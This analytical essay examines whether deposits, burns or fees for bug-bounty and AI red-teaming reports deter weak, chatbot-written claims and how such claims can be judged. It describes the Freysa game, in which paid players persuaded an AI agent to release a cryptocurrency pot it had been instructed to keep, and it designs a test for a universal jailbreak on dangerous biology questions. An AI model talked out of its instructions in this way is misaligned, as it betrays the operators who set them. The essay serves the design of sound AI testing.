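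The contest also suggests that requiring a demonstration may not be enough. The terms published by Immunefi, the platform that hosted it, in *Audit Comp* excluded reports that lacked steps to reproduce the fault or showed only that a piece of code could be reached. About 70% of the submissions were still invalid. A reader who had taken part in another cryptocurrency project's competition told Cohen that judges there read hundreds of reports to find a few valid issues. In this reader's experience, chatbots write demonstrations that only simulate the attack and are hard to follow or refute.

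In October, Jump Crypto introduced the burn and doubled its rewards until 20 November. Valid reports would earn $2,000 to $200,000, so the regular rewards must be $1,000 to $100,000. For faults involving Alpenglow, it tripled the rewards, to as much as $300,000. No figures for the period after the change seem to be public.

The next table shows what a tester could expect to gain from three kinds of claim. It assumes that a report costs $2 to write and that nobody else has reported the fault. The 60% and 0.5% chances are hypothetical and come from the earlier worked example.

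| Claim | Regular reward, no charge | Regular reward, 1 SOL burn | Doubled reward, 1 SOL burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault, 60% chance of being valid | +$598 | +$498 | +$1,098 |
| Minor fault, 0.5% chance | +$3 | −$97 | −$92 |
| Most serious fault, 0.5% chance | +$498 | +$398 | +$898 |

The combination should work well for minor faults, since it rewards careful testers more than before and makes guessing unprofitable. For the most serious faults, it makes guessing more profitable than it was with no charge, because doubling a $100,000 reward adds far more to the value of a guess than a $100 burn takes away. Jump Crypto could therefore get fewer weak reports of minor faults but more weak reports of supposedly catastrophic ones.

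Duplicate reports make the charge harsher for testers who report minor faults. At the doubled minimum reward of $2,000, a tester sure of being first would need about a 5% chance of being right to break even. If half of valid reports were duplicates, as in the spring, the tester would need about 10%. Once the minimum returns to $1,000, that rises to about 20%.

The doubled rewards may also be lower than those the team offered a few months earlier. Immunefi's *Frankendancer* (2024) sets out the terms of the team's bounty on a related version of the software. The terms, last updated in June 2026, list no charge and offer $5,000 for a minor fault and up to $500,000 for a critical one. If the October programme replaced that bounty, the doubled rewards were only 40% of the old ones. The comparison is rough because the two may cover different code and grade faults differently, but it means a fall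 in reports could come from the smaller rewards rather than the burn.

### Separating the charge from everything else

Firedancer's developers also use AI to screen reports, and Ng describes the burn as an additional measure, so if their queue gets shorter, the AI might be the reason. HackenProof requires a minimum reputation in some programmes, and by October 2026 it was also using AI to triage 70% of its submissions without human involvement. People handle the remaining 1,800 or so of the 6,100 monthly reports, which is fewer than HackenProof received in December. The platform's staff could therefore have less to read even if no programme had ever charged a fee.

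The Ethereum Foundation also raised its maximum reward from $250,000 to $1 million, but only for critical bugs, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A higher maximum attracts both experts and people hoping for a lucky guess, so it could hide the effect of a small burn on the number of reports.

Anza's contest had no free phase to compare with. Its ordinary bounty had excluded Alpenglow while the team developed it, so this was outsiders' first chance to earn money by finding faults in it. Solana Compass' *Anza announces Alpenglow bug bounty competition before Solana consensus mainnet* (2026) describes a plan from 17 July in which testers would report through GitHub, and does not mention a charge. When the contest opened on 5 August, Anza had its own submission portal and a burn. It may have decided on the charge in those weeks, or already decided on it in July without announcing it.

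A programme that changed only its charge would still have trouble interpreting its figures for 2026. Several platforms told Ng that AI-assisted reports surged in February, when more capable models came out. Immunefi's submissions in the first nine months of the year were 136% higher than a year earlier. If a programme's reports would have risen that much without a charge, and the charge halved them, the programme would still see a small increase and might conclude that the charge had failed.

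It would be easy to make the opposite error about report quality. curl's reports improved in spring 2026 although testers never paid anything. If Stenberg had introduced a $100 deposit in February instead of dropping the rewards, he could reasonably have credited the deposit with an improvement that mostly came from better AI tools.

Zcash's grants committee cited curl's recovery when it closed its own bounty. In *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, the committee predicts that Zcash will follow the same path, and calls the existing arrangement a "disclosure lottery". Instead of requiring a deposit with each report, it stopped paying bounties and is working on access to an AI tool that would let developers look for faults themselves.

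One participant in the discussion described a third option, requiring computing work instead of money, probably as a joke at the expense of a suspected bot. According to the post, nobody would read a report unless it came with the solution to a mathematical puzzle that computers can solve only by trial and error. The committee's announcement contains no such rule, and a computer making ten billion guesses a second would need about 30,000 years on average to solve the puzzle. An easier puzzle could work like a small burn and wouldn't require a wallet, but it would least deter people with a lot of computers, who may be the ones sending reports in bulk.

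There is no measured improvement on record in the quality of reports that anyone can attribute to a deposit, a fee or a burn. The effect on volume is unknown, because the only good count of reports comes from before a charge was introduced. The economic argument that charges deter bulk guessing is still sound where the charge is large enough relative to the reward, but in several of these programmes it is too small, at least for the most valuable faults.

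### Paying for each attempt

People have also paid to attack AI systems, in games that charge for every try. In November 2024 the makers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message trying to persuade it to release the pot. The fee started at $10 and rose by 0.78% with every message, and most of it went into the pot. After 195 people had sent a total of 482 messages, the last message succeeded and its sender won about $47,000.

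Freysa's makers ran more rounds, and other developers copied the format. The first game shows that people will pay to test an AI system if the prize is large and visible. It is weaker evidence that they would put down a deposit to report a fault, because people presumably also played for the fun of a public contest with a growing jackpot. Reporting a fault to a company is less fun, and the tester may wait weeks for a verdict.

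The fee also had a different purpose from a deposit. No expert had to triage the 481 failed messages, because the agent either released the money or didn't. The fee mainly paid for the prize, so the players funded the reward, as a developer does in a normal bounty. It also limited attempts, which cost more than $400 each by the end, and players made only two or three on average.

That is a bad way to ration adversarial testing, because testers learn from failed attempts. Trying fifty variations of a message on Freysa near the end of the game would have cost a player more than $20,000.

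Testers pay a deposit for each report they submit, while attempts to find a fault are free. The table shows what two imaginary testers would pay under three kinds of $100 charge, before any reward. The first makes fifty attempts, finds a fault, checks it and sends one valid report. The second makes no attempts and sends fifty false reports written by a chatbot.

| What the charge applies to | Careful tester: 50 attempts, 1 valid report | Careless tester: no attempts, 50 false reports |
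|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | $5,000 | $0 |
| Each claim, refunded if valid | $0 | $5,000 |
| Registration, once | $100 | $100 |

If a developer charged for attempts but not for reports, only the testers it wants would pay. Freysa had no separate reports, so unwanted testers could not take part for free. Doing without reports works only where software can recognise success immediately, as it can when an agent gives away money.

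A charge per attempt also makes it harder to tell why testers failed. If nobody had persuaded Freysa to release the money, the reason might have been that its instructions were hard to overcome, or that people stopped trying because each message cost $400. A developer who wants evidence that a model is robust should therefore be wary of charging for attempts, even when the money goes to the winner.

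Bittensor is a cryptocurrency network divided into markets called subnets, each of which pays participants for a particular kind of computing work. Some subnets, such as RedTeam, set security challenges. Participants pay a non-refundable fee to register with a subnet. The fee rises when many people want to join, and participants who score badly can lose their place to newcomers and have to pay again to rejoin.

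A registration charge is a poor way to make testers check each claim, because once they have registered, they can send bad submissions at no extra charge until they risk being banned. The charge does make it more expensive to escape a ban or a bad reputation by opening a new account. If every new account cost $100, a spammer banned after every two false reports would pay $50 a report, while a tester in good standing would pay only once.

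## Who decides whether a counterexample is valid?

Staff can usually check a reported fault in ordinary software by running the tester's program on the version of the code named in the report. Reports about AI systems are harder to check because most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one conversation and a full answer in the next. Turning the randomness off reduces the variation but doesn't end it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can reach slightly different totals. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *TAO*, the scheme for checking that someone has run an AI model honestly, has to allow for these rounding differences.

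The developer may also have updated the model, its hidden instructions or the filter that screens its answers since the tester used the system. If staff then fail to reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether the report was false or the update fixed the fault.

People looking at the same answer may disagree about whether it is harmful or biased. Software has a milder version of this problem. For example, curl's team often agrees that a bug exists but not that it affects security.

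### Turning a claim into a test

A developer can prevent many of these disagreements by publishing the test before anyone submits a claim. Suppose a developer says that its model refuses ten dangerous questions about biology, and offers a reward for a universal jailbreak. Its rules might be:

- Staff test the version of the model, filter and settings that the report names. The developer keeps each version for 90 days after replacing it.
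- They ask each of the ten questions ten times, in a new conversation each time.
- An answer passes if it contains at least four of the five points in a reference answer, with no mistake that would make the procedure fail. Two specialists grade it separately, and a third breaks ties.
- A question counts as answered if at least five of its ten answers pass, and the tester wins if at least eight questions count.

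A tester now submits a borderline claim. In the official runs, seven questions count easily. For the eighth, one specialist passes five answers and the other passes four, because they disagree about an answer that has four of the five points but gives a wrong temperature. The third specialist decides that the procedure would still work at that temperature, so the answer passes, the eighth question counts and the tester wins.

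The developer decided what "harmful" means when it chose the questions and wrote the reference answers. The specialists therefore didn't have to agree on a definition and were left with a narrower question about temperature.

Chance can still affect the verdict, as it can under OpenAI's rule for attacks on agents. The next table shows how often the verdict on the eighth question would be wrong if the attack's true success rate were slightly below or above 50%.

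| Runs of the question | Attack works 45% of the time, but the question counts | Attack works 55% of the time, but the question doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 2% |

A machine can easily produce 400 answers, but specialists can't grade that many for every question. The developer could reserve the extra runs for questions whose results are close to the threshold.

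The same results could decide whether a tester gets the deposit back. The developer might return it to anyone whose method gets at least four questions answered, even though the reward requires eight. The developer would then keep the deposits of people who send invented jailbreaks without penalizing testers who narrowly miss the reward, and nobody would have to judge a tester's honesty.

A fixed test covers only the faults that the developer thought of, so a tester who finds a dangerous question outside the test has no valid claim. The developer would therefore need a second route for reporting unexpected faults, in which a person judges each claim and, preferably, the tester doesn't risk a deposit.

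### Proving which model ran

Testers also need some assurance that the developer is checking the version in which they found the fault. *TAO* describes a possible method, intended to catch providers that secretly run a cheaper model than the customer ordered.

The model's owner first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. The provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the result. For a limited time, a challenger can rerun the calculation and dispute the result.

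Since two honest runs may not match exactly, the researchers measured how far they differ. They ran 50 inputs through each model on several types of chip, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and set the tolerance at three times those differences. If the challenger's result differs from the provider's by more than the tolerance, the provider divides the calculation into parts and the challenger picks the first part where the results differ by too much. They repeat this until one operation is left, which takes 11 to 13 rounds if they halve the calculation each time. A mathematical limit on rounding error settles the clear cases. For the rest, a committee reruns the operation and votes.

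In tests on 1,000 inputs, no honest run set off a dispute, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers also tried to change models' answers while staying within the measured tolerances, and never succeeded. When they used only the mathematical limit, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on one language model, which is why the scheme needs a committee. The scheme's economic calculations use a 0.1% chance of missing a fraud, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

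A developer could publish the same kind of fingerprint for each version covered by its bounty. An independent judge with access to the model could then confirm that the version was the right one and rerun the tester's prompt. A company that keeps its model secret would have to grant that access by contract. These checks would not help the judge decide whether the model's answer was dangerous.

### A bias claim that data can settle

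Software can check one kind of bias claim without a human judge. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) designed a bounty for models that make predictions with a known right answer, such as whether someone has a job. A tester submits a rule that picks out a group of people and a model meant to make better predictions for that group. The software tests both on data the developer has withheld from testers.

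The size of the improvement is

μ·Δ

where μ is the group's share of the population and Δ is how far the tester's model reduces the error rate within the group. If the group is 10% of the population and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the improvement is 0.01, or one percentage point off the overall error rate. The developer chooses a target size, ε, and the software accepts any claim that reaches three-quarters of it on the held-out data. With enough data, it will almost certainly accept every improvement of at least ε and reject every one below ε/2.

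Requiring testers to supply the better model excludes complaints about errors that no model could avoid. A tester might correctly report that a face recognition system does badly on blurry photographs, but if the photographs don't contain enough information, no model could do better. Checking the improvement on held-out data guards against cherry-picking. If a tester collects a hundred of a model's mistakes and calls them a group, a rule that fits only those cases will show no improvement on new people.

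After accepting a claim, the software adds the tester's model to the system and uses it for that group. It also checks that the change has not made the system noticeably worse for groups that earlier testers helped. Each accepted claim reduces the overall error by at least ε/2, and the error can't fall below zero, so the software can accept at most 2/ε claims. A developer that pays in proportion to the improvement therefore knows its maximum bill in advance. It would also have little use for a deposit, since checking a false claim takes only computing time.

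The requirement also excludes some real complaints. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that the held-out data can't reveal errors about people the developer never sampled. A tester also can't build a better model if the data lack the information needed to reduce a group's errors. The researchers suggest that if many testers fail to reduce those errors, the developer should take that as a sign to collect better data.

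Someone who can show that a model mistreats people may not know how to train a replacement. The researchers propose tools that would automate part of this work. Chatbots pose a harder problem because much of what they produce has no agreed right answer. To show that a model gives worse career advice to one group, a tester would first need a standard for good advice.

Small groups are also at a disadvantage, because the test multiplies the improvement by the group's share of the population. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut the error rate for people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business from 22.6% to 14.5%. This group was only 0.2% of the population, so the improvement after multiplication was about 0.00017. A developer would have to set ε very low to accept it, and the full guarantee requires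 steeply more held-out data as ε falls. Even with ε at 0.05, the formula requires about 9 million examples to handle a million submissions with a 5% chance of failure. At that setting, only two of the team's fifteen improvements would have qualified, one for men and one for women.

Twitter's image-cropping contest used written submissions and human judges instead. This took more work, but it let testers raise problems that no held-out data would show.

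### What wrong verdicts cost honest testers

Where people decide, they will sometimes reject valid claims. If e is the chance of a wrongful rejection, b the reward and d the deposit, a tester who is certain of a fault can expect

(1 − e)·b − e·d

The table gives the result for a $5,000 reward, leaving out the tester's time.

| Chance of wrongful rejection | Open bounty | $100 deposit | $5,000 deposit |
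|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4,750 | $4,745 | $4,500 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $3,980 | $3,000 |
| 60% | $2,000 | $1,940 | −$1,000 |

If a valid counterexample has a 20% chance of being wrongly rejected, the tester loses $1,000 on average before any deposit. A $100 deposit adds $20 to that loss, and a $5,000 deposit adds $1,000. A developer with unreliable judges can charge a small deposit without adding much to honest testers' losses, but a large one would make wrongful rejections much more expensive for them. A search that took $3,500 worth of time would be worth doing in the open bounty or with the small deposit, but not with the large one.

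Wrongful rejections are probably most common for claims that are hard to judge, such as those about bias. When the deposit equals the reward, reporting a fault loses money on average if the chance of rejection is above 50%. Testers would then stick to faults that are easy to prove, and the developer would hear less about the others.

*TAO*'s formula leaves out the deposit an honest challenger loses after a wrong verdict. This omission also matters much more when judges are unreliable. Suppose a challenge costs $50 to prepare, the challenger's deposit is $1,000, and a winning challenger receives half of what the other side forfeits. With a 0.1% chance of a wrong verdict, the other side must forfeit about $100 for an honest challenger to break even on average, whether or not the formula counts the lost deposit. With a 20% chance, the required forfeit is $125 if the formula ignores the deposit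 and $625 if it counts it.

### Disputes with money on both sides

The best records of such disputes come from cryptocurrency rather than AI testing. UMA is a system that settles questions of fact for other software. One of its main users is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and someone must declare the result before winners get paid.

According to Polymarket's documentation, a proposer states the result and puts down a bond, typically of $750. Others then have two hours to dispute the result, and must put down a bond to do so. If nobody disputes it, the result stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that too, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer. A proposer who was wrong, or who proposed a result too early, loses the whole bond.

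Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket up to the end of November 2025, or about 1%. UMA's *managed proposers* gives a rate of about 1.3%, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) about 1.5%. Undisputed answers may still be wrong, since errors that nobody notices also go undisputed. Many of the questions are also much easier to settle than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

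Most disputes end quickly. Nechepurenko found that about 89% of disputes in the newer versions of the system led to a new proposal, typically within an hour. When someone disputed the new proposal too, settling the question typically took another three to four days. A tester could reasonably wait that long for a verdict.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes decided before June 2026. In 54% of them, voters ruled that the proposal had come too early. These proposers may well have been right about the result, so a forfeited bond is often a penalty for proposing too early rather than for making a false claim.

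One such case followed a NASCAR race in July 2025. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a trader who proposed results for all 40 drivers one minute after the finish, with a $750 bond on each. Other users disputed all 40 because the trader had not waited for the official inspection of the cars. The inspection confirmed the winner, but the early proposals still failed, and under Polymarket's rules the trader stood to lose $30,000 for accurate results. A tester could similarly lose a deposit by reporting a real fault in a version the developer had not yet added to the bounty.

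UMA's voters have also made a more serious mistake. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, and people posted bonds to dispute the proposed answer of yes, but the voters upheld it. Liu and colleagues note that the system offers no further recourse when the vote is wrong.

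The voters' incentives help to explain how this can happen. UMA penalises those who vote against the final result, so voters gain by predicting the majority's answer, whether or not it is true. Voting power is also concentrated. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how such markets work, the five largest holders controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, which was enough to decide a result. UMA reports that 99.6% of disputes end in a strong consensus and treats this as a sign of accuracy, but voters trying to match each other can easily agree on a wrong answer.

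Some questions put to voters have no clear answer. Polymarket's users, for example, disagreed over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's outfit counted as a suit. Liu and colleagues argue that penalising "incorrect" votes makes little sense in such cases, and recommend clearer wording and rules for edge cases before the market settles. Developers who offer bounties for "harmful" answers face the same problem.

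UMA has since introduced approved proposers for Polymarket. UMA says that open proposing worked well and that it made the change because of rapid growth. But vetting was evidently still needed even with a $750 bond, which is several times larger than most deposits in bug bounties.

### Who profits from a rejection?

A developer that judges claims about its own system has a conflict of interest even without deposits, because rejecting a valid claim saves it the reward. If the reward is $5,000 and the developer keeps a $100 deposit when it rejects a claim, it gains $5,100 by rejecting a valid one, only 2% more than it would gain without the deposit.

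Deposits can make invalid claims profitable for the developer. If it keeps forfeited deposits and they exceed the cost of triage, it has a reason to attract as many invalid claims as possible and to leave its rules vague.

The operator of the kind of sham bounty Cohen warns about could make $50,000 by collecting $100 from each of 500 testers. The operator would reject every valid counterexample, so testers couldn't protect themselves by checking their work carefully.

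A developer could also use unfair terms to make its system look safe. When the security firm OpenZeppelin (2023) reviewed UMA's code, it warned that someone making a claim could choose a very short dispute period, a bond too large for most challengers, or a biased judge. The claim would then stand because nobody could realistically dispute it. An AI developer could do the same by demanding a $10,000 deposit, accepting reports for one weekend, and then announcing that nobody had broken its model.

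If the developer gives forfeited deposits to charity or destroys them, it no longer profits from invalid claims, but it still saves $5,000 by rejecting a valid one. An outside judge, like the trusted third party in Schechter's market, deals with both problems if the judge's pay doesn't depend on the verdict. *TAO* doesn't fully meet that condition. In its random audits, committee members share part of the forfeited deposit if they find cheating and receive a fee if they don't. Unless the two amounts are equal, members earn more from one verdict than the other.

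If the developer remains the first judge, a tester could appeal to an outside panel by putting down a second deposit. Suppose the developer wrongly rejects 20% of valid claims, the panel corrects 80% of those mistakes, and the appeal deposit is $500. A tester who is certain they have found a fault that pays $5,000 can then expect to gain $4,776 on average, compared with $3,980 without appeals. Someone with a false claim and a 2% chance of fooling the panel would lose $388 on average by appealing, so few would try.

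*SoK* suggests larger panels and larger deposits at each further stage of a dispute. This makes a verdict harder to buy and adds expense only when the dispute continues. Liu and colleagues propose a similar system for prediction markets, where anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers. The voters responsible for a wrong result would lose their own money, and some of it would compensate the people they harmed.

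The developer could also put down a bond, which it would lose if the panel overturned its verdict. The size depends on how often that happens. If q is the share of wrongful rejections that testers appeal and win, and B is the bond, rejecting a valid claim stops being profitable when

B > (1 − q)·(b + d)/q

The bond has to be more than $5,100 if testers overturn half of the wrongful rejections, and more than $15,300 if they overturn only a quarter because most of them give up. Making appeals easy therefore reduces the bond that the developer has to put down.

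Outside judges need payment too. Liu and colleagues simulated the cost of getting enough of UMA's voters to check the evidence properly. In their middle scenario, $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets the system could handle. Experts who can judge a dangerous answer in biology would probably charge more, and the developer would have to trust them with the material. A panel that charged $1,000 would be a reasonable expense in a dispute over $50,000, but it would cost four times as much as a $250 reward.

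## Does a deposit drive away testers who would have found real faults?

A good adjudicator can only help testers who submit their claims. Someone who has found a real fault may still decide not to pay $100 to report it, and then the developer will never learn what it missed. The break-even formulas leave out most of these cases because they assume that testers have the money, understand the rules and can use the payment system.

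### Who stays away

A tester who is right gets the deposit back, but has to have the money first. Someone with five findings under review needs $500 that they can do without until the verdicts arrive. An engineer in California would hardly notice, but in a poorer country $500 can be more than a month's pay. Google's reward programmes paid 632 testers from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

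Other testers have the money but no easy way to send it. Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits are a bigger burden for people without ordinary bank accounts. Taking deposits in cryptocurrency helps some of them but puts off people who have never used a digital wallet.

Newcomers have trouble predicting what a programme will accept, and even experts get this wrong. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys. Triage staff wanted proof that an attacker could exploit the keys, which would have required a real attack. Without that proof, they closed the reports as merely informative and paid nothing. Under a rule like HackenProof's, GitGuardian could also have lost its deposit.

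Academics may be unable to use their employer's money for a deposit. A university can pay for computing time or travel, but it may have no procedure for approving a payment it would lose if a stranger disagreed with the researcher. The researcher would then have to risk their own money on a report that mainly benefits the developer.

The last group is people who find a fault by chance while using a product. Wang and colleagues call them "incidental" researchers and think they make up most of Google's testers. They could matter even more for faults in a chatbot's behaviour, since millions of ordinary users ask questions that no security expert would think of. These people don't plan to earn money from testing, so a request for a deposit gives them a good reason not to report what they found.

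Nobody seems to have measured how many people in any of these groups a deposit deters.

### Honest testers and duplicates

Suppose a tester is certain of a fault worth $500, but there is a 70% chance that someone else has already reported it.

| Rule | First to report | Duplicate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty, or a deposit refunded for duplicates | $500 | $0 | $150 |
| $100 deposit lost on duplicates | $500 | −$100 | $80 |
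| $100 burn | $400 | −$100 | $50 |

The burn cuts this tester's expected earnings by two-thirds, from $150 to $50, even though the report is correct. If the report takes two hours to write and the tester values an hour at $40, it is worth sending without the burn but not with it.

A 70% chance is high given how common duplicates are. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of bug bounty submissions are duplicates, and warns that testers may spend weeks on a fault that pays only the first person to report it. With a 35% chance, the same tester could expect $325 with a refundable deposit and $225 with the burn.

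A burn might usefully push testers away from obvious faults and towards obscure ones. But everyone who notices an obvious fault might then assume that someone else has reported it, so that it never gets reported.

A developer could also share the reward among everyone who reports the same fault within, say, a week. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment comparing a contest with a single winner to one that divided the same prize according to each person's share of the total achievement. The divided prize drew more entrants and more total achievement. Sharing is harder to apply to a bounty, because a second report of the same fault adds little, and a tester could claim extra shares by getting friends to send copies. Refunding the deposit for duplicates is simpler and avoids the worst of the loss.

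### What happened when Google raised its rewards

The best evidence on how testers respond to money comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bounty for the first time since 2013. The maximum for a fault in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues, who worked on the study at Google, compared the 18 months before the reward increase with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 distinct, confirmed faults from 487 testers. They used two other Google bounties, whose posted rewards had not changed, as a comparison. They ended the main analysis in December 2024, before AI tools for finding faults became popular and other companies raised their rewards.

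Testers found about 48 faults a month after the increase, up from 35, a rise of 37%. It is less clear that the money caused the rise. The estimated jump in July 2024 itself was 10 extra faults a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The overall rise also disappeared when the researchers left out faults in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty, with fresh publicity, that October.

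High-value faults responded more strongly to changes in the reward. Economists measure this response as elasticity, here the percentage change in the number of faults divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of faults.

| Type of fault | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
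| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 |
| Most sensitive systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 |

The elasticity estimate of 7.24 is based on very few cases, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. The published percentages imply about six faults in the most sensitive systems during the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Still, Wang and colleagues have their best evidence of a causal effect for this group. The two comparison bounties showed no significant increase in any type of fault.

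The result for severe faults is a reason not to read too much into the other results. The average reward for severe faults more than tripled, from about $2,300 to $7,600, but testers found only 55% more of them.

Experienced testers moved towards high-value faults, and the share of faults from moderately sensitive systems fell by half. About the same number of people joined each month, but a few of the newcomers were unusually productive. None of these few had come from Google's other bounties. They may have come from other companies' bounties, or the higher rewards may have led them to work harder than earlier newcomers.

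### Why a raise says little about a charge

If testers responded to a deposit as they would to an equivalent pay cut, Google's elasticities could be used to predict its effect. A tester with a 60% chance of being right would lose $40 on average from a $100 deposit, the same as if a $5,000 reward were cut by $67, or 1.3%. An elasticity of 1.34 would then mean 1.8% fewer reports of exceptional merit, and an elasticity of 7.24 would mean about 10% fewer faults reported in the most sensitive systems.

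The prediction is probably too low. A deposit can exclude a tester who has no savings, and a higher reward has no equivalent effect on that tester. Testers who hardly reacted to Google's raise might also react strongly to a charge. Wang and colleagues think incidental testers need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile but care little about anything beyond that. Such a tester might send the same report for $500 or $1,500, but not if they first had to open an account and pay into it.

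An earlier study by Sridhar and Ng, cited by Oyama and colleagues, used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on HackerOne and also estimated that the number of reports responded only weakly to rewards. Sridhar and Ng concluded that testers' main motives were not financial. People who test for reputation, practice or the public good have less prize money to offset a lost deposit, so their weak response to higher rewards is no reason to expect that they would respond weakly to a deposit.

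Google's study also counts only confirmed faults, so it contains no estimate of how invalid reports respond to money.

### When fewer testers are better

Losing testers isn't always bad for a contest's sponsor. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models research tournaments in which the sponsor offers a fixed prize for the best innovation. Each contestant works less hard as the field grows, because the chance of winning shrinks, so letting everyone in is not the best policy. An entry fee is one way to keep the field small.

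Fullerton and McAfee (1999) extended this idea in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* to contestants who differ in how cheaply they can do research. Auctioning the places can select the most efficient ones. The reason for keeping the field small is easiest to see when all contestants are equally efficient. If the sponsor wants a total amount of research effort Z, each unit of effort costs c, and each of m contestants has a fixed cost γ of getting started, then a sponsor who collects the best entry fee ends up paying

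Z·c + m·γ

Each additional contestant adds γ without adding to the total effort, so the cheapest field has two contestants, the smallest number that still compete.

*Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* covers 2,775 people whom the organisers assigned at random to 755 software contests. Most did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better, so reducing the number of testers could make a bounty's best ones less productive. List, Van Soest and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* that the effect of rivals also depends on luck. In their theory, more rivals reduce effort when good results are rare and increase it when they are common, so Taylor's argument should apply best to systems with few faults left to find.

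These models suit a sponsor who needs one winning design and can ignore the rest, but a developer who receives the best report of a fault still has all the other faults to fix. If an AI system has 20 faults and each tester has a 5% chance of finding any given one, 40 testers would find about 17 faults. If half the testers left, the remaining 20 would find about 13. To find 17, each of them would need nearly a 10% chance of finding each fault, or almost twice the skill or effort.

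Real software bounties seem to need many testers for this reason. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that a programme with twice as many testers as another typically had 2.1 times as many faults found. Each tester found only a limited number of faults in any one programme before the next became too hard to find, so the researchers recommend recruiting newcomers over trying to keep past winners.

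The comparison may exaggerate what each tester adds, since a programme with many easy faults attracts more people. A deposit also wouldn't deter testers at random. If it deterred only people who were guessing, the developer would miss few faults, as in the earlier worked example. But if it deterred a user who found a fault by chance, or a good tester without $100, the developer could lose a way of looking at the system that nobody else has.

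A bounty for one universal jailbreak is closer to Taylor's tournament, especially when only the first tester to succeed wins. Even with such a bounty, blocking one jailbreak leaves any others in place.

### Why testers stop looking at safer systems

A tester will search only if the chance of finding something, multiplied by the reward, covers the cost of the search. If a search takes $2,000 worth of time and the reward is $50,000, it is worth doing if the chance of success is at least 4%. As the developer repairs faults, the chance falls below that level and testers leave, although some faults may remain. If the chance halves, the developer has to double the reward to keep them.

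A deposit discourages testers further because even careful ones sometimes raise false alarms. The next table assumes that the reward is $5,000 and that 5% of searches end with something that looks like a fault but isn't. It leaves out the cost of searching.

| Chance of finding a real fault | Average reward per search | Share of apparent finds that are real | Average loss, $100 deposit | Average loss, $1,000 deposit |
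|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | 80% | $5 | $50 |
| 5% | $250 | 50% | $5 | $50 |
| 1% | $50 | 17% | $5 | $50 |

The tester is equally careful in every row, but most of the apparent faults found in the safest system are not real. A $100 deposit reduces the expected reward by 0.5% in the first row and by 10% in the last. A $1,000 deposit reduces it to zero in the last row, so nobody would have a financial reason to test the safest system.

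Cryptocurrency systems that accept a claim unless someone disputes it in time, as UMA does, have a similar problem. Engineers call them "optimistic". In *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, Li models them as a game between one possible cheat and one possible challenger. If nobody ever cheated, checking would be a waste of money. If nobody checked, cheating would pay. The only stable outcome is that both happen some of the time, with the probabilities

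chance of cheating = c/t

chance of checking = π/T

where c is the cost of checking, t the challenger's reward, π the gain from cheating and T the penalty for getting caught. If checking costs $50, the reward is $1,000, cheating gains $10,000 and the penalty is $40,000, then there is a 5% chance of cheating and a 25% chance that anyone checks. Undetected cheating therefore happens 3.75% of the time. If tying up a deposit costs the challenger another $20, the chance of cheating rises to 7%.

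Adding challengers doesn't solve the problem, because they share the reward. With these numbers and an unlimited number of challengers, the chance of cheating would be about 5.8%. Li also argues that a large enough crowd may not check at all. That seems doubtful, since under the model's rules anyone who checked alone would collect the whole reward.

Unlike Li's cheat, an AI developer may not know about the faults it leaves in a system. But a developer tempted to spend less on safeguards has more reason to do so if it expects nobody to look for faults.

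Li observes that several cryptocurrency projects have ended up relying on goodwill. Ethereum, for example, stopped rewarding people who report cheating by the computers that run the network, and the instructions for one widely used program describe checking for such cheating as altruistic. A deposit would be a poor fit for a system that depends on volunteers.

### Planting a fault

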